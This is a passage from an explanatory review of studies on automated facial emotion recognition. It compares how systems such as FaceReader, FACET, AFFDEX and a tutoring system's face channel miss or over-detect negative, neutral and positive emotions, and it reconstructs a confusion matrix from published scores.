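| Face++ | 17% | 20% | 53% | 32% |
| FaceReader 8 | 18% | 60% | 49% | 21% |

All three systems gave far too few negative labels, even on a lenient count that accepts "sad" for an angry face. Azure and FaceReader gave too many neutral labels instead. Face++ gave only slightly too many neutral labels, and its main error was labelling more than a third of the stills "surprise", although only 11% showed it. Küntzler and colleagues suspect that the systems mistook the open mouths of speaking actors for surprise.

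People made errors similar to the software's. The 101 volunteers who rated the pictures chose "neutral" much more often for emotional faces in the film stills than for those in the posed photographs, and they mistook disgust for anger more often than they recognised it as disgust. Overall, they did about as well as Azure on the stills. The volunteers saw a single picture, whereas the coders had labelled whole scenes, so some emotions that both people and software missed may not have been visible in the face. That cannot explain all the software's errors, because the volunteers recognised fear and anger in the stills better than any of the three systems did.

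### Spontaneous reactions

The broadest comparison of systems, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020), used 937 videos. In 467 of them, students and university staff posed an emotion on request. The other 470 showed students' spontaneous reactions to film and television scenes. The eight systems labelled between 48% and 62% of the videos correctly, compared with 72% for the majority choice of 14 human observers. The two best systems came close to the observers on the posed videos, but most systems did worse on the spontaneous ones.

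These totals are weak evidence about negative emotions, because the spontaneous videos included only 38 of sadness, 13 of fear and 3 of anger, compared with 196 of happiness, 119 of disgust and 101 of surprise. The scoring also ignored neutral, as in Skiendziel and colleagues' test of FaceReader 7, so it cannot show a lean towards that label.

In a larger study, happiness was another common wrong answer. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, ran FACET, the most accurate system in the eight-way comparison, on 3,812 videos. It labelled 70% of the posed videos correctly but only 45% of the spontaneous ones. Happiness had the highest recall and fear the lowest. In three of the five spontaneous collections, FACET labelled 50% to 91% of the surprised and fearful faces as happy. Human observers also did worse on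 spontaneous expressions in a smaller test with 162 of the videos.

Results for individual emotions are easier to compare when a test uses the same number of clips for each. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) tested an early version of AFFDEX on 250 spontaneous clips, 50 for each of five emotions. It left out anger because there were too few clips. AFFDEX correctly identified 94% of the happiness clips, 24% each of the disgust and surprise clips, 16% of the fear clips and 14% of the sadness clips.

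The high recall for happiness came with many false alarms. AFFDEX labelled about 132 clips as happy, though there were only 50 happy clips, and just 36% of those labels were correct. It labelled 62% of the fear clips and 59% of the disgust clips as happy. It labelled only about 10 clips as sad, 7 of them correctly. In all, it gave about 73 negative labels, though 150 clips were negative.

The scoring in this test did not allow "neutral" as an answer, so every weak expression had to be labelled as an emotion. Some of the "happy" labels may also accurately describe a smile. Most of the people in the clips were watching films chosen to produce a particular emotion, and people sometimes smile at something disgusting or startling. Krumhuber and colleagues suggest the same explanation for FACET's errors.

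### Parents at home

Laboratory clips usually show a well-lit face from the front. *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software* (Burgess, Culpin and colleagues, 2023) used 65 videos that parents in Britain recorded at home with head-mounted cameras while feeding or playing with their babies. FaceReader 8 detected the parent's face for only about 25% of the time that a human coder could see it. Poor light, fast movement, sideways views and toys or spoons in front of the face caused failures.

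In the frames where both FaceReader and the coder found a face, the coder labelled about 62% neutral, 31% positive, 4% negative and 3% surprised. FaceReader labelled 83% positive. It labelled only 6% of the coder's negative frames as negative and 91% as positive. It also labelled 92% of the coder's neutral frames as positive, so in this study too the software missed negative emotion, but it did not overuse the neutral label.

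Oddly, FaceReader labelled 29% of the frames that the coder called positive as "neutral", but only 1% of those that the coder called neutral. Two numbers in the published table may have been swapped, although the average happiness scores (0.85 for mothers and 0.56 for fathers, on a scale from 0 to 1) support the table as published.

Burgess and colleagues then tested whether statistical models could predict the coder's label from FaceReader's eight emotion scores. They report accuracies of 80% for surprised, 76% for positive, 68% for neutral and 54% for negative expressions, and conclude that the scores predict surprised and positive expressions well but negative ones poorly.

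The result for surprise is weaker than it looks. According to the paper, the model found 81% of the surprised frames and correctly rejected 34% of the others. But only 3% of the frames were surprised, so such a model would have an accuracy of about 35%:

0.03 × 0.81 + 0.97 × 0.34 = 0.35

Swapping the two figures gives a sum of 0.80, exactly the accuracy in the paper. The same swap also makes the figures for the other three categories fit, so the paper probably has the two columns the wrong way round. If so, the model found only about a third of the surprised frames and 60% of the positive ones. The finding for negative expressions hardly changes, because the model was right about half the time whether or not the frame was negative, which is no better than chance.

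### Did the face show nothing, or did the software miss it?

Software can miss a negative emotion either because the person's face doesn't show it or because the software fails to detect it on the face. Better software can correct only the second problem.

An experiment on automated driving contains examples of both. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator for *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. In the most critical ride, the car took a corner fast and braked hard for a pedestrian. The participants turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt, and sensors measured their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Both measures showed clear discomfort.

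The researchers could analyse the faces of 24 participants. Their main emotion model labelled 15 of them neutral throughout the critical ride. Of the other nine, eight showed a happy expression, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, which may have been relief. Four showed surprise, and fear was never the dominant label. (How systems compare with self-report in other live settings is the subject of the next section.)

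Van Elburg and colleagues watched the recordings, compared them with the comfort ratings and saw no facial reaction that the model had missed. Most of these participants apparently showed no facial reaction at all. However, the researchers could also have missed small movements, because the light was dim, the camera was above the screen and some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses. The participants also knew that they were in no real danger, so they may have felt uncomfortable without feeling afraid. The absence of fearful faces is therefore less surprising than the absence of any reaction.

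A second model failed in the other way, labelling every face from the simulator neutral. It did the same when the researchers recorded themselves making exaggerated expressions in front of a webcam. The model had excellent results on standard test sets. Without the webcam test, its output would have looked like further evidence that the participants' faces were still.

Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle activity that is hard to see. In *Read My Face*, Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues (2020) showed 43 students pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures while electrodes recorded the muscles that lower the brow and raise the corners of the mouth. They also analysed video of the same faces with FaceReader 7. The table gives, in standard deviations, the largest difference each method found between the students' reactions.

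| Comparison | Electrodes | FaceReader |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and neutral pictures | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Unpleasant and neutral pictures | 0.56 | 0.14 |

FaceReader detected the reaction to pleasant pictures as well as the electrodes did, but the small difference it measured between unpleasant and neutral pictures was not statistically significant. The students' faces did react to the unpleasant pictures, so at least part of the gap comes from the software missing reactions that were there. Some of the muscle activity may have been too slight for any camera to pick up.

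This experiment also gives a faint hint of the opposite lean, towards negative readings. Five seconds after a neutral picture appeared, FaceReader's valence score had fallen by 1.9 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 2.9 points for unpleasant pictures. The researchers considered whether the program scored neutral reactions too negatively, but thought it more likely that the program was insensitive to unpleasant ones. Neutral pictures of this kind are known to produce slightly unpleasant facial reactions.

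When untrained students posed for FaceReader 7.1, the action units it measured distinguished fear from neutral almost perfectly, but its fear score stayed low. This is the clearest case of missed information, because the program measured the face well enough but lost the information when it converted those measurements into emotion scores.

### Neutral as the default answer for weak expressions

Software often labels weak expressions neutral because they look more like the neutral faces in its training pictures than like the intense examples of fear or disgust. Küntzler and colleagues also attribute the many neutral labels to the weaker expressions in films. Smiles are less affected, partly because untrained people still smile strongly on request. When the scoring leaves out neutral, as in the test of AFFDEX on spontaneous clips, weak expressions must get another label, and many are labelled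 "happy". The parents' videos are an exception, because FaceReader could have labelled the faces "neutral" but mostly labelled them "happy".

The studies that found missed negative emotion involved weak expressions, and most also used test sets with many negative cases and few or no neutral ones. About half of the film stills were negative and only 17% were neutral. In the balanced test of AFFDEX, 60% of the clips were negative and none were neutral. Such sets are good tests of recall for negative emotions but poor tests of over-detection, because they contain few or no neutral faces that a system could mislabel as negative.

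The parents' videos and the driving experiment are better tests of over-detection, because most of the faces in them were neutral, and neither showed much of it. FaceReader labelled about 5% of the parents' neutral frames negative. In the simulator, sadness, disgust, anger and fear together made up 4% of the main model's total score, although the ride was meant to be unpleasant. But the parents were playing with or feeding their babies, and the passengers were watching the road. Neither group was working on a difficult problem, unlike the students using Kar and colleagues' mathematics tutor.

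## Do systems report negative emotion when people say they feel fine?

Some systems do. In a study of conversations with a robot, the software labelled most faces disgusted or angry, while most participants said they had felt happy, calm or attentive. In other live studies, the software gave mostly neutral or happy labels, even when people reported discomfort or sadness. All these studies compare the software's output with self-report rather than observers' labels.

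### Conversations with a robot

Dragut and colleagues found the strongest negative lean, in a study where 20 participants each had two conversations with a humanoid robot. A language model wrote the robot's lines to evoke a particular emotion, most often surprise or disgust in the first conversation and happiness for everyone in the second. A neural network called SilNet labelled the participant's emotion from their face, and the language model separately labelled it from the words.

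Of the network's 40 facial labels, 14 were disgust and 11 were anger, together 62.5%. Participants reported happiness 14 times, calm 9 times and attention 8 times. When they reported attention, the network labelled their expression as disgust in five of the eight cases. It labelled most of the calm participants angry, disgusted or sad. Two participants reported feeling neutral, and it labelled one angry and the other disgusted.

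The network had no labels for calm or attention, so Dragut and colleagues left out the conversations after which people reported a state it could not detect. It labelled 23.8% of the rest correctly, compared with 16.7% for guessing. These figures suggest that it had no neutral label either. A chance level of 16.7% is one in six, which fits the six basic emotions without neutral. Removing the 9 calm, 8 attentive and 2 neutral reports leaves 21 conversations, and 5 correct labels out of 21 make 23.8%.

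With so few conversations, this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. A program that picked one of six labels at random would get at least 5 of 21 right about a quarter of the time, and one that always answered "happiness" would get 14 right. The missing labels can't explain all the errors. The network could label a face happy, but with only five correct labels in total, it must have missed at least 9 of the 14 cases in which people reported happiness.

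The analysis of the participants' words agreed with self-report in 45% of the 40 conversations, including 12 of the 14 happy ones. Its mistakes were of a different kind, as it tended to label a speaker's present feeling negative when they felt fine but were telling a story about having been scared. Dragut and colleagues recommend giving words more weight than faces. Their results support this for happiness, but the text analysis missed seven of the eight attentive participants.

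Dragut and colleagues attribute the negative facial labels to a "poker face". They think people look serious when talking to a machine because they are concentrating, treat the conversation as a test or find it unnatural, and that the network labels a serious face angry or disgusted. The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On five-point scales, their average satisfaction was 4.2 after the first conversation and 4.1 after the second, and they felt slightly more relaxed than energetic.

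These ratings describe how participants felt, so they do not show whether participants frowned, as the explanation assumes. The network may instead give negative labels to faces that an observer would call neutral. The study reports no human coding of the recordings and no second system run on them. Testing the network on the researchers' own faces could have helped to tell which explanation is right. A test like this exposed a faulty model in the driving experiment by van Elburg and colleagues.

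There is some independent evidence that people smile less at machines. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* compared live interviewers with a pre-recorded one. AFFDEX gave the interviewees average joy scores of 15 and 18 in the two live conditions and 4 in the recorded one. Their scores for the other emotions were similar in all three conditions, so in this study fewer smiles did not lead to higher anger or disgust scores.

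### A day of office work

People at a computer also tend to show little on their faces, but in one study the software usually labelled them neutral. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, followed 15 employees of a technology company through one working day. A webcam on top of each monitor pointed down at about 30 degrees, and the software scored seven emotions and neutral, producing 104 hours of output. Every half hour, the participants wrote in a diary what they were doing and how they felt.

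The diary entries were in the participants' own words, such as "enthusiastic" or "irritated", so two of the researchers coded each entry as positive, neutral or negative. They reduced the software's labels to the same three classes, counting surprise as positive. They then compared each entry with the output from the five minutes before it, because someone who feels happy at 9:30 has not necessarily felt happy since 9:00. They had both kinds of data for 215 entries.

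Neutral had the highest score almost all the time. For 11 of the 15 participants, it scored highest in every five-minute interval of the day. The emotion detector came from Microsoft, whose software also labelled too many posed photographs and film stills as neutral, although the versions may differ.

Kaur and colleagues found that negative emotions came first more often than positive ones only when they excluded neutral and took the strongest of the remaining seven emotions. The strongest of these can still have a very low score. Suppose that the average scores over five minutes are 0.88 for neutral, 0.05 for anger, 0.04 for happiness and 0.03 for everything else. The interval is neutral overall, but it counts as angry once neutral is excluded, because anger scored 0.01 more than happiness.

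The valence of the strongest emotion the software detected matched the diary in 35.4% of cases. The diaries contained a fairly even mix of positive, neutral and negative entries, so guessing would have matched about a third of them. The most common errors were neutral or negative labels when the diary entry was positive.

Kaur and colleagues first tried replacing the strongest emotion with "spikes", moments when an emotion scored at least 0.20 and was above the person's average for the day. They ignored any emotion that was present for 90% of the day. This raised the match only slightly, to 36.3%.

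The researchers then took the work context into account by changing negative or neutral labels to positive when a participant was typing or using the mouse more than usual and leaning towards the screen. They chose this rule because participants had said in interviews that they considered deep engagement in a task a good state. With this rule, the spikes matched the diaries in 58.6% of cases.

The match rose to 58.6% because the rule overrides the facial label whenever someone is working intensively, not because the software became better at recognising faces. The researchers based the rule partly on interviews with the same people they tested it on, so it might work less well for others. The same rule lowered the match from 35.4% to 30.2% when they applied it to the strongest emotion instead of the spikes. It also raised the number of neutral diary entries wrongly counted as positive from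 11 to 28.

The interviews explain some individual errors. One participant, whose output contained a lot of anger, was short, sat far from the screen and looked up at it while working. Friends had also said this participant looked angry at work, so the label matched what other people saw but not how the participant felt. Another participant's yawns were labelled "surprise", which the researchers counted as positive, so tiredness could raise the positive count. A third often glanced sideways at people walking past the office and suspected that this caused their high contempt scores.

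The diaries were also incomplete. One participant forgot to record their excitement at finding a useful paper, which the software had registered as surprise. Another forgot to mention feeling happy after a meeting. When participants reviewed the output the next day, they judged 183 of the 215 points (85%) accurate, far more than had matched the diaries. But they were also judging the record of their computer activity, and seeing the output may have influenced them.

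### Selfies in daily life

The tendency towards negative labels can also differ from person to person. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people in the United States to use the commercial system MorphCast on their phones for about a week. For each entry, participants photographed their face and wrote down how they felt before they saw the system's output. MorphCast scores the six basic emotions and neutral, and adds adjectives such as "suspicious" or "longing".

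Several participants noticed that the system kept making the same mistake about them. One man got "neutral" whatever he felt. Three participants often got "sad" when they were not sad. Two repeatedly got "disgust", and one of them found the label offensive because it seemed to suggest that he himself was disgusting. Another said MorphCast labelled his normal face suspicious and distrustful, which reminded him of teachers who had blamed him for things he had not done.

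One of the participants with a "sad" face said the label changed to "happy" when she smiled and went back to "sad" when she stopped. It was correct when she really was sad, so for her the system had good recall for sadness but poor precision. She concluded that the system was not exactly wrong, because her resting face looks sad. Another participant already knew that her own resting face looked sad, because friends often asked whether she was all right when she was only lost in thought.

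The "disgust" labels were sometimes right about valence. One of the two participants said he got them whenever he was in a bad mood, although he felt no disgust. A study that pooled the negative emotions would have counted some of these labels as correct. But he also got the label when he felt nothing in particular, and those labels would still have been wrong.

Howell and colleagues don't report match rates, so their study can't establish how common such errors are. They set out to encourage scepticism about the technology, told participants about its risks beforehand and chose to highlight unusual experiences. Participants also knew they were taking a picture for the software to analyse. The interviews do show that a system can lean towards sadness for one person and towards neutral for another, which an average over all users would hide.

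### Students watching a video

In *Mirror Hearts*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found a milder difference among 32 students who watched a 15-minute video about augmented reality. Their software estimated valence and arousal from the webcam picture instead of choosing between emotion classes. After the video, but before seeing the software's results, the students marked the moments when they had felt something and chose one of ten emojis for each.

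The researchers compared positive, high-arousal states, such as excitement, with negative, low-arousal states, such as boredom. In the software's output, the two were about equally common, with an average positive-to-negative ratio of 0.96. In the students' own reports, the average ratio was 2.47. One student said he looked bored in the captured pictures, although he had been intrigued by what he was learning.

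Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. The positive group contained four emojis and the negative group three, which gave students more ways to report a positive state. Students used each positive emoji 1.18 times on average and each negative one 0.59 times, so they still chose a given positive emoji twice as often. The software also produced estimates throughout the video, while the average student marked only eight moments, and people are more likely to mark a striking moment than a dull one.

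Chen and colleagues suspect that the students reported too little negative emotion. A third of the students said in interviews that memory and attention affected what they reported, and that they noticed sleepiness and boredom less. If the students did underreport negative emotion, some of the software's negative estimates were right. But the software was also not very accurate. In its developers' tests, it scored only 0.44 for valence and 0.45 for arousal on the concordance scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study therefore shows a gap between the software's estimates and the students' reports, but not how much of that gap is the software's error.

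### Video calls and cars

The clearest example of the opposite lean comes from video calls. Marx, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, had 104 people talk in pairs from separate rooms. Partners took turns describing recent experiences that had made them angry, happy or sad. After each story, both partners rated their own joy, anger and sadness from 1 to 6. FACET analysed 30 frames a second, and the researchers counted an emotion as present when the program gave it a probability of at least 80%.

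The table gives the averages for the person telling the story.

| Topic of the story | Self-rated joy | Self-rated anger | Self-rated sadness | Frames with joy | Frames with anger | Frames with sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something that made them angry | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Something that made them happy | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 64% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Something that made them sad | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 51% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

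FACET almost never reported anger or sadness, whether people felt happy, angry or sad. During sad stories, speakers rated their sadness well above their joy, but FACET detected joy in half of the frames. Listeners showed joy in 35% of frames during sad stories and 68% during happy ones, so their faces did respond to the topic.

People often smile at a stranger out of politeness, even while telling a sad story, so many of these happy labels may describe the face correctly. The high threshold also removed weak signs of anger and sadness. FACET itself may also lean towards happiness, since it labelled many surprised and fearful faces as happy in tests by Krumhuber and colleagues. Marx and colleagues conclude that the face is not the main way people convey negative emotions in video calls.

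In driving studies, the most common label is usually neutral, but not always. In the uncomfortable simulator ride that van Elburg and colleagues tested, neutral made up 92% of the main model's total score. They also summarise two older studies. In one, a simulator study with 31,180 usable images, 94.3% were labelled neutral, 4.4% happy and about 1% negative. In the other, eight people watched videos of automated driving, and the software reported sadness more often than neutral.

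*Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026) studied milder reactions in a driving simulator where the vehicle did unexpected but harmless things. Participants' ratings confirmed that they felt surprise, confusion and frustration. The researchers expect to need new algorithms for camera views in which a lowered head hides part of the face. Even with a perfect view, most systems would have no correct label for confusion or frustration, because the standard seven classes include neither.

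Some studies find that scores from facial expressions track reported feelings well. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* reports correlations of 0.46 and 0.87 between FaceReader's valence score and self-reported valence in two groups of participants. Even the higher correlation can't rule out a negative lean, because correlation, unlike concordance, isn't reduced when one score is consistently lower than the other.

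### What the studies have in common

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the next table shows.

| | System | Camera | Activity | Possible labels | Main lean compared with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragut and colleagues | SilNet | Position not stated | Talking to a robot | Apparently six emotions without neutral | Disgust and anger |
| Kaur and colleagues | Microsoft detector | Above the monitor, pointing down | Office work | Seven emotions and neutral | Neutral, or negative once neutral is removed |
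| Howell and colleagues | MorphCast | Phone | Daily life | Six emotions, neutral and extra adjectives | Varies by person |
| Chen and colleagues | Valence and arousal model | Webcam | Watching an educational video | Continuous scales | Too few positive states |
| Marx and colleagues | FACET | Above the monitor | Talking to a stranger | Joy, anger and sadness, each counted separately | Joy |
| van Elburg and colleagues | DDAMFN++ | Above the screen | Riding in a simulator | Six emotions and neutral | Neutral |

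A high camera is not enough to produce negative labels. Three of the studies placed the camera above the screen, and the main label was neutral in two of them and joy in the third. The angle may still matter for individuals, such as the short office worker who looked up at the monitor.

The activity seems to matter more, mainly because it affects how much people smile. FACET detected joy in most frames when people talked to each other. People who worked alone, watched a video or talked to a machine often reported positive feelings that the software did not detect. This failure to detect positive feelings is the most general finding in these studies, but it doesn't determine which label the software gives instead.

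That choice depends partly on which labels are available. The office software could return "neutral" and usually did, while the robot's network apparently could not. But the lack of a neutral option doesn't always lead to negative labels. When researchers tested AFFDEX on spontaneous clips without a neutral option, it labelled most of the fearful and disgusted faces happy. SilNet's tendency to report disgust and anger must therefore also come from the network itself, the participants' faces or both.

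None of the studies that found a lean towards negative labels tested a second system on the same faces, so their results can't separate these causes. The evidence that a system gives mostly negative labels to people who feel fine comes mainly from one network and 20 people. The evidence that systems miss when people are calm, attentive or quietly happy is broader. For example, Kar and colleagues' mathematics tutor missed most of its students' neutral and positive states.

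## What does a 98% recall for negative emotion show?

MathBuddy, the mathematics tutor, detected 98% of negative states but missed most neutral and positive ones. It labelled more than four out of five student messages negative, so the high recall is weak evidence that it recognises negative emotion well.

The 30 participants, aged 15 to 55, each solved a geometry problem and a probability problem with the tutor, spending at most ten minutes on each. In one session the tutor adapted its replies to the emotion it detected, and in the other it only recorded the emotion. For the adaptive session, Kar and colleagues report 60% accuracy against the participants' corrected labels and the following scores for each class.

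| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Positive | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

### How the tutor chooses a label

The tutor assigns one label to each student message, using a face channel and a text channel. The face channel runs face-api.js, a JavaScript library that classifies webcam frames as happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted or neutral. Kar and colleagues reduced these labels to positive, neutral and negative, and with those three labels it was 76% accurate on 189 test photographs.

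The text channel is a small language model that rates each message for engagement, boredom and neutrality, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). Kar and colleagues trained it on labels from a larger language model, and the best version was 62% accurate. People find the task hard too, as the four annotators who labelled messages by hand reached an agreement score of only 40% in their first round.

The tutor then translates the labels from both channels into three classes.

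| Class | Labels from the face | Labels from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Happy | Engagement |
| Neutral | Neutral, surprised | Neutral |
| Negative | Angry, sad, fearful, disgusted | Boredom |

Surprise counts as neutral because it can be pleasant or unpleasant.

When the channels disagree, the system always chooses a positive or negative label over a neutral one. If one label is positive and the other negative, it uses the one with the higher confidence. Suppose a student frowns while typing "so the angle is 40 degrees?" If the face channel returns "angry" and the text channel returns "neutral", the system labels the message negative, however high the confidence of the neutral label. Kar and colleagues favoured non-neutral labels because they thought the tutor could adapt its teaching better to a student who shows some emotion.

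Doctors face a similar choice when they combine two tests for a disease. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes a "believe the positive" rule, which counts a patient as positive if either test is positive. The rule finds more of the sick patients but also produces more false alarms. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a formula for how these false alarms add up. If each of the tutor's channels misclassified 40% of neutral messages, and their errors were unrelated, the combination would misclassify 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%.

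The final label goes into the instructions for the language model that writes the tutor's replies. These instructions tell the model to motivate a student in a negative state and to challenge one in a positive or neutral state. (Another passage of the paper has the tutor motivate neutral students as well.)

### Recovering the confusion matrix

The published scores don't include a confusion matrix, but they contain enough information to reconstruct most of it. Let n, u and p be the shares of messages that were negative, neutral and positive according to the corrected labels. Recall times a class's share gives the correct labels of that class, and dividing this by precision gives all the labels of that class. Both the true shares and the label shares must add up to 1, and the correct labels must add up to the accuracy:

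n + u + p = 1

0.98n / 0.57 + 0.15u / 0.71 + 0.41p / 0.79 = 1

0.98n + 0.15u + 0.41p = 0.60

The correct labels are about 49% negative, 34% neutral and 17% positive. The system labelled about 84% of all messages negative, including about 70% of those that were neutral or positive.

Rounding makes some of these figures uncertain. An accuracy of 0.604 would also round to 60%, but it would raise the positive share from 17% to 22% and lower the negative share only from 49% to 48%.

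Participants sent 225 messages in the adaptive session, and each cell of the matrix has to be a whole number, which limits the possible matrices. For two classes, *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes listing every whole-number matrix and keeping those that reproduce the published scores after rounding. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) used a similar reconstruction to look for mistakes in 2,456 published results, but about a third came with too little information to check.

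Only three combinations of class totals and correct labels fit all of MathBuddy's scores. Two of them differ by a single message, and the matrix below shows one of those two. The scores don't determine the off-diagonal cells exactly, so each of those cells could be one higher or lower.

| Corrected label | System: negative | System: neutral | System: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 107 | 1 | 1 | 109 |
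| Neutral | 64 | 12 | 3 | 79 |
| Positive | 18 | 4 | 15 | 37 |
| Total | 189 | 17 | 19 | 225 |

In the third combination, 106 messages are negative, 65 neutral and 54 positive, and the system labelled 183 of the 225 negative. Across all three combinations, the system labelled 81% to 84% of messages negative, including 66% to 71% of the neutral and positive ones. These figures are a reconstruction based on the assumption that Kar and colleagues calculated their scores from all 225 messages.

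The matrix also shows that when participants reviewed the labels, they changed 82 of the 189 negative labels to neutral or positive, but only 2 of the 36 other labels to negative. The system gave only 36 labels that were not negative, so it could not have missed more than 36 negative messages.

If the tutor followed its published instructions, those 82 wrong labels led it to motivate students whom it should have challenged. The participants don't seem to have minded much, since their average ratings were generally higher for the adaptive session than for the other one. But people may like a tutor that encourages them at almost every step, so the ratings don't confirm that the labels were right.

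### A program that always answers "negative"

A program that labelled every message negative would have perfect recall for negative messages. For this reason, *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper that derives baseline scores for classifiers, warns against using recall alone to measure overall performance. The next table compares the all-negative program with MathBuddy, using the reconstructed matrix.

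| Score | MathBuddy | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, negative | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Precision, negative | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| F1, negative | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Average recall | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0 |

(With the shares from the equations instead of whole numbers, the program's precision would be 0.49 and its F1 0.66.)

MathBuddy's F1 of 0.72 is only 0.07 above 0.65, the best score a program could expect without any information about the student. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a program with no information about individual cases gets its highest expected F1 by giving every case the label. Even the 0.07 margin may be too high, because participants saw the system's labels before deciding whether to change them.

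The system did better than chance, though. It found 107 of the 109 negative messages, whereas assigning its 189 negative labels at random would have found about 92, a recall of 84%. Its rare neutral and positive labels were much more informative than its negative ones. Of the 36 messages that received a neutral or positive label, 34 were not negative. A negative label raised the probability that a message was negative only from 48%, the share among all messages, to 57%.

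If only 20% of the messages in a class were negative, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.26, so about three out of four negative labels would be wrong.

All these figures come from only 30 people, who sent seven or eight messages each on average. Messages from the same person are not independent, because someone whose resting face looks sad may receive the same wrong label every time. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of 700 recordings from ten people. The system classifies seven of the ten people correctly, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 35% to 93%. Kar and colleagues give no results per participant, so a few people could account for many of the errors.

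### Which channel produced the negative labels?

The published scores are for the two channels combined, but the text channel can't have produced the negative labels. Its only negative label is boredom, which scored 0 in all 460 messages from the two sessions. Boredom did occur in the messages that Kar and colleagues labelled by hand, which they chose to represent the three labels equally.

If the system worked as described, every negative label came from the face, because the combination rule can pass on a negative label or replace it with a positive one, but can't create one. The face channel must therefore have returned a negative label for at least 81% of messages. The robot's network in the study by Dragut and colleagues apparently had no neutral label, which may have contributed to its negative lean. A missing neutral label can't explain the tutor's results, because face-api.js can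 label a face neutral and the tutor also uses "neutral" when it finds no face.

The study's measurements of facial expressions are hard to reconcile with so many negative labels. In the adaptive session, neutral expressions lasted 7.1 seconds on average, positive ones 1.1 seconds and negative ones 0.65 seconds. The face channel chooses the label with the largest total duration, after giving less weight to older expressions, so it should usually have chosen neutral. The neutral average is somewhat misleading, because it varied widely between participants and most expressions of every kind lasted less than two seconds. But negative expressions were still brief, and their weighted total would have had to exceed that of neutral expressions before most messages to produce so many negative labels.

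One possible explanation is that the preference for non-neutral labels also applied within the face channel. A half-second frown could then have outweighed a long neutral stretch. Kar and colleagues write that any hint of a non-neutral emotion rules out neutrality, but they describe this as a rule for merging the two channels, not for merging moments within one channel. They don't report which label the face channel gave each message, so we can't tell from the published results whether this happened.

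The paper also gives no scores for the face channel alone against the corrected labels. The channel's 76% accuracy on photographs is a poor substitute, because the photographs didn't show these students working on these problems. The 98% is therefore the recall of a tutoring system that merges two channels by a particular rule, and the recall of face-api.js on its own is unknown.

### Subtle emotions or the combination rule?

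Kar and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed neutral and positive states. The first is that these states are subtler than negative ones or depend more on context. In the reconstructed errors, however, the system labelled 17 to 19 of the 22 misclassified positive messages negative and only 3 to 5 neutral. If the students' pleasure had shown only as faint smiles, the software would probably have labelled their faces neutral, as commercial systems did with many weak expressions in film stills.

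Subtle expressions should also have hidden some negative states, since mild frustration may show little on the face, yet the participants changed only two labels to negative. Subtlety may have made the task harder, but it doesn't explain why the errors leaned towards negative labels. It better explains why the text channel failed to detect boredom, because students typing answers to geometry problems rarely mention being bored.

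The second explanation is the combination rule, which is designed to suppress neutral labels. Whenever the text channel correctly returned "neutral" and the face channel returned a negative label, the rule discarded the correct answer. This fits the recall of 0.15 for neutral.

But the rule favours positive labels over neutral as strongly as it favours negative ones, so by itself it should have turned many neutral messages positive, especially as the text channel could detect engagement but never detected boredom. Instead, of the 67 neutral messages the system mislabelled, 63 to 65 were labelled negative and only 2 to 4 positive. The preference over neutral also can't explain why the system labelled about half of the positive messages negative, because the system uses confidence to choose between positive and negative labels. The third combination of totals leads to the same conclusions.

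The combination rule therefore explains why so few neutral labels remained, but not why negative labels replaced them. The face channel must also have produced many negative labels, either because face-api.js misread the students' faces or because of how the tutor merged face-api.js's readings over time. Kar and colleagues recorded the face and text predictions separately, so they could test this by scoring the face labels alone and by applying a different combination rule to the same data.

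## Why is a smile easy to detect and a calm or concentrating face easy to misread?

A smile is a large movement of the mouth that few other expressions share. A concentrating face often has lowered brows and narrowed eyes, which are also part of an angry face. A calm face hardly moves, so its resting shape and the camera angle affect the label more. These causes may help explain why some systems report negative emotion in people who feel fine. However, most of the evidence comes from human observers or from measurements of single movements, not from the emotion labels these systems produce.

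### Movements that emotion classes share

The table lists the action units that typically make up each expression. These lists differ slightly between authors, and a real expression rarely includes every action unit listed.

| Emotion class | Typical action units |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 6 (raised cheeks), 12 (raised lip corners) |
| Surprise | 1 and 2 (raised inner and outer brows), 5 (raised upper lids), 25 to 27 (open mouth) |
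| Fear | 1, 2, 5, 25 and 26, as in surprise, plus 4 (lowered brows) and 20 (stretched lips) |
| Anger | 4, 5, 7 (tightened lids), 10 (raised upper lip), 17 (raised chin), 23 and 24 (tightened and pressed lips), 25, 26 |
| Disgust | 9 (wrinkled nose), 10, often 17 and 25 |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15 (lowered lip corners), 17 |

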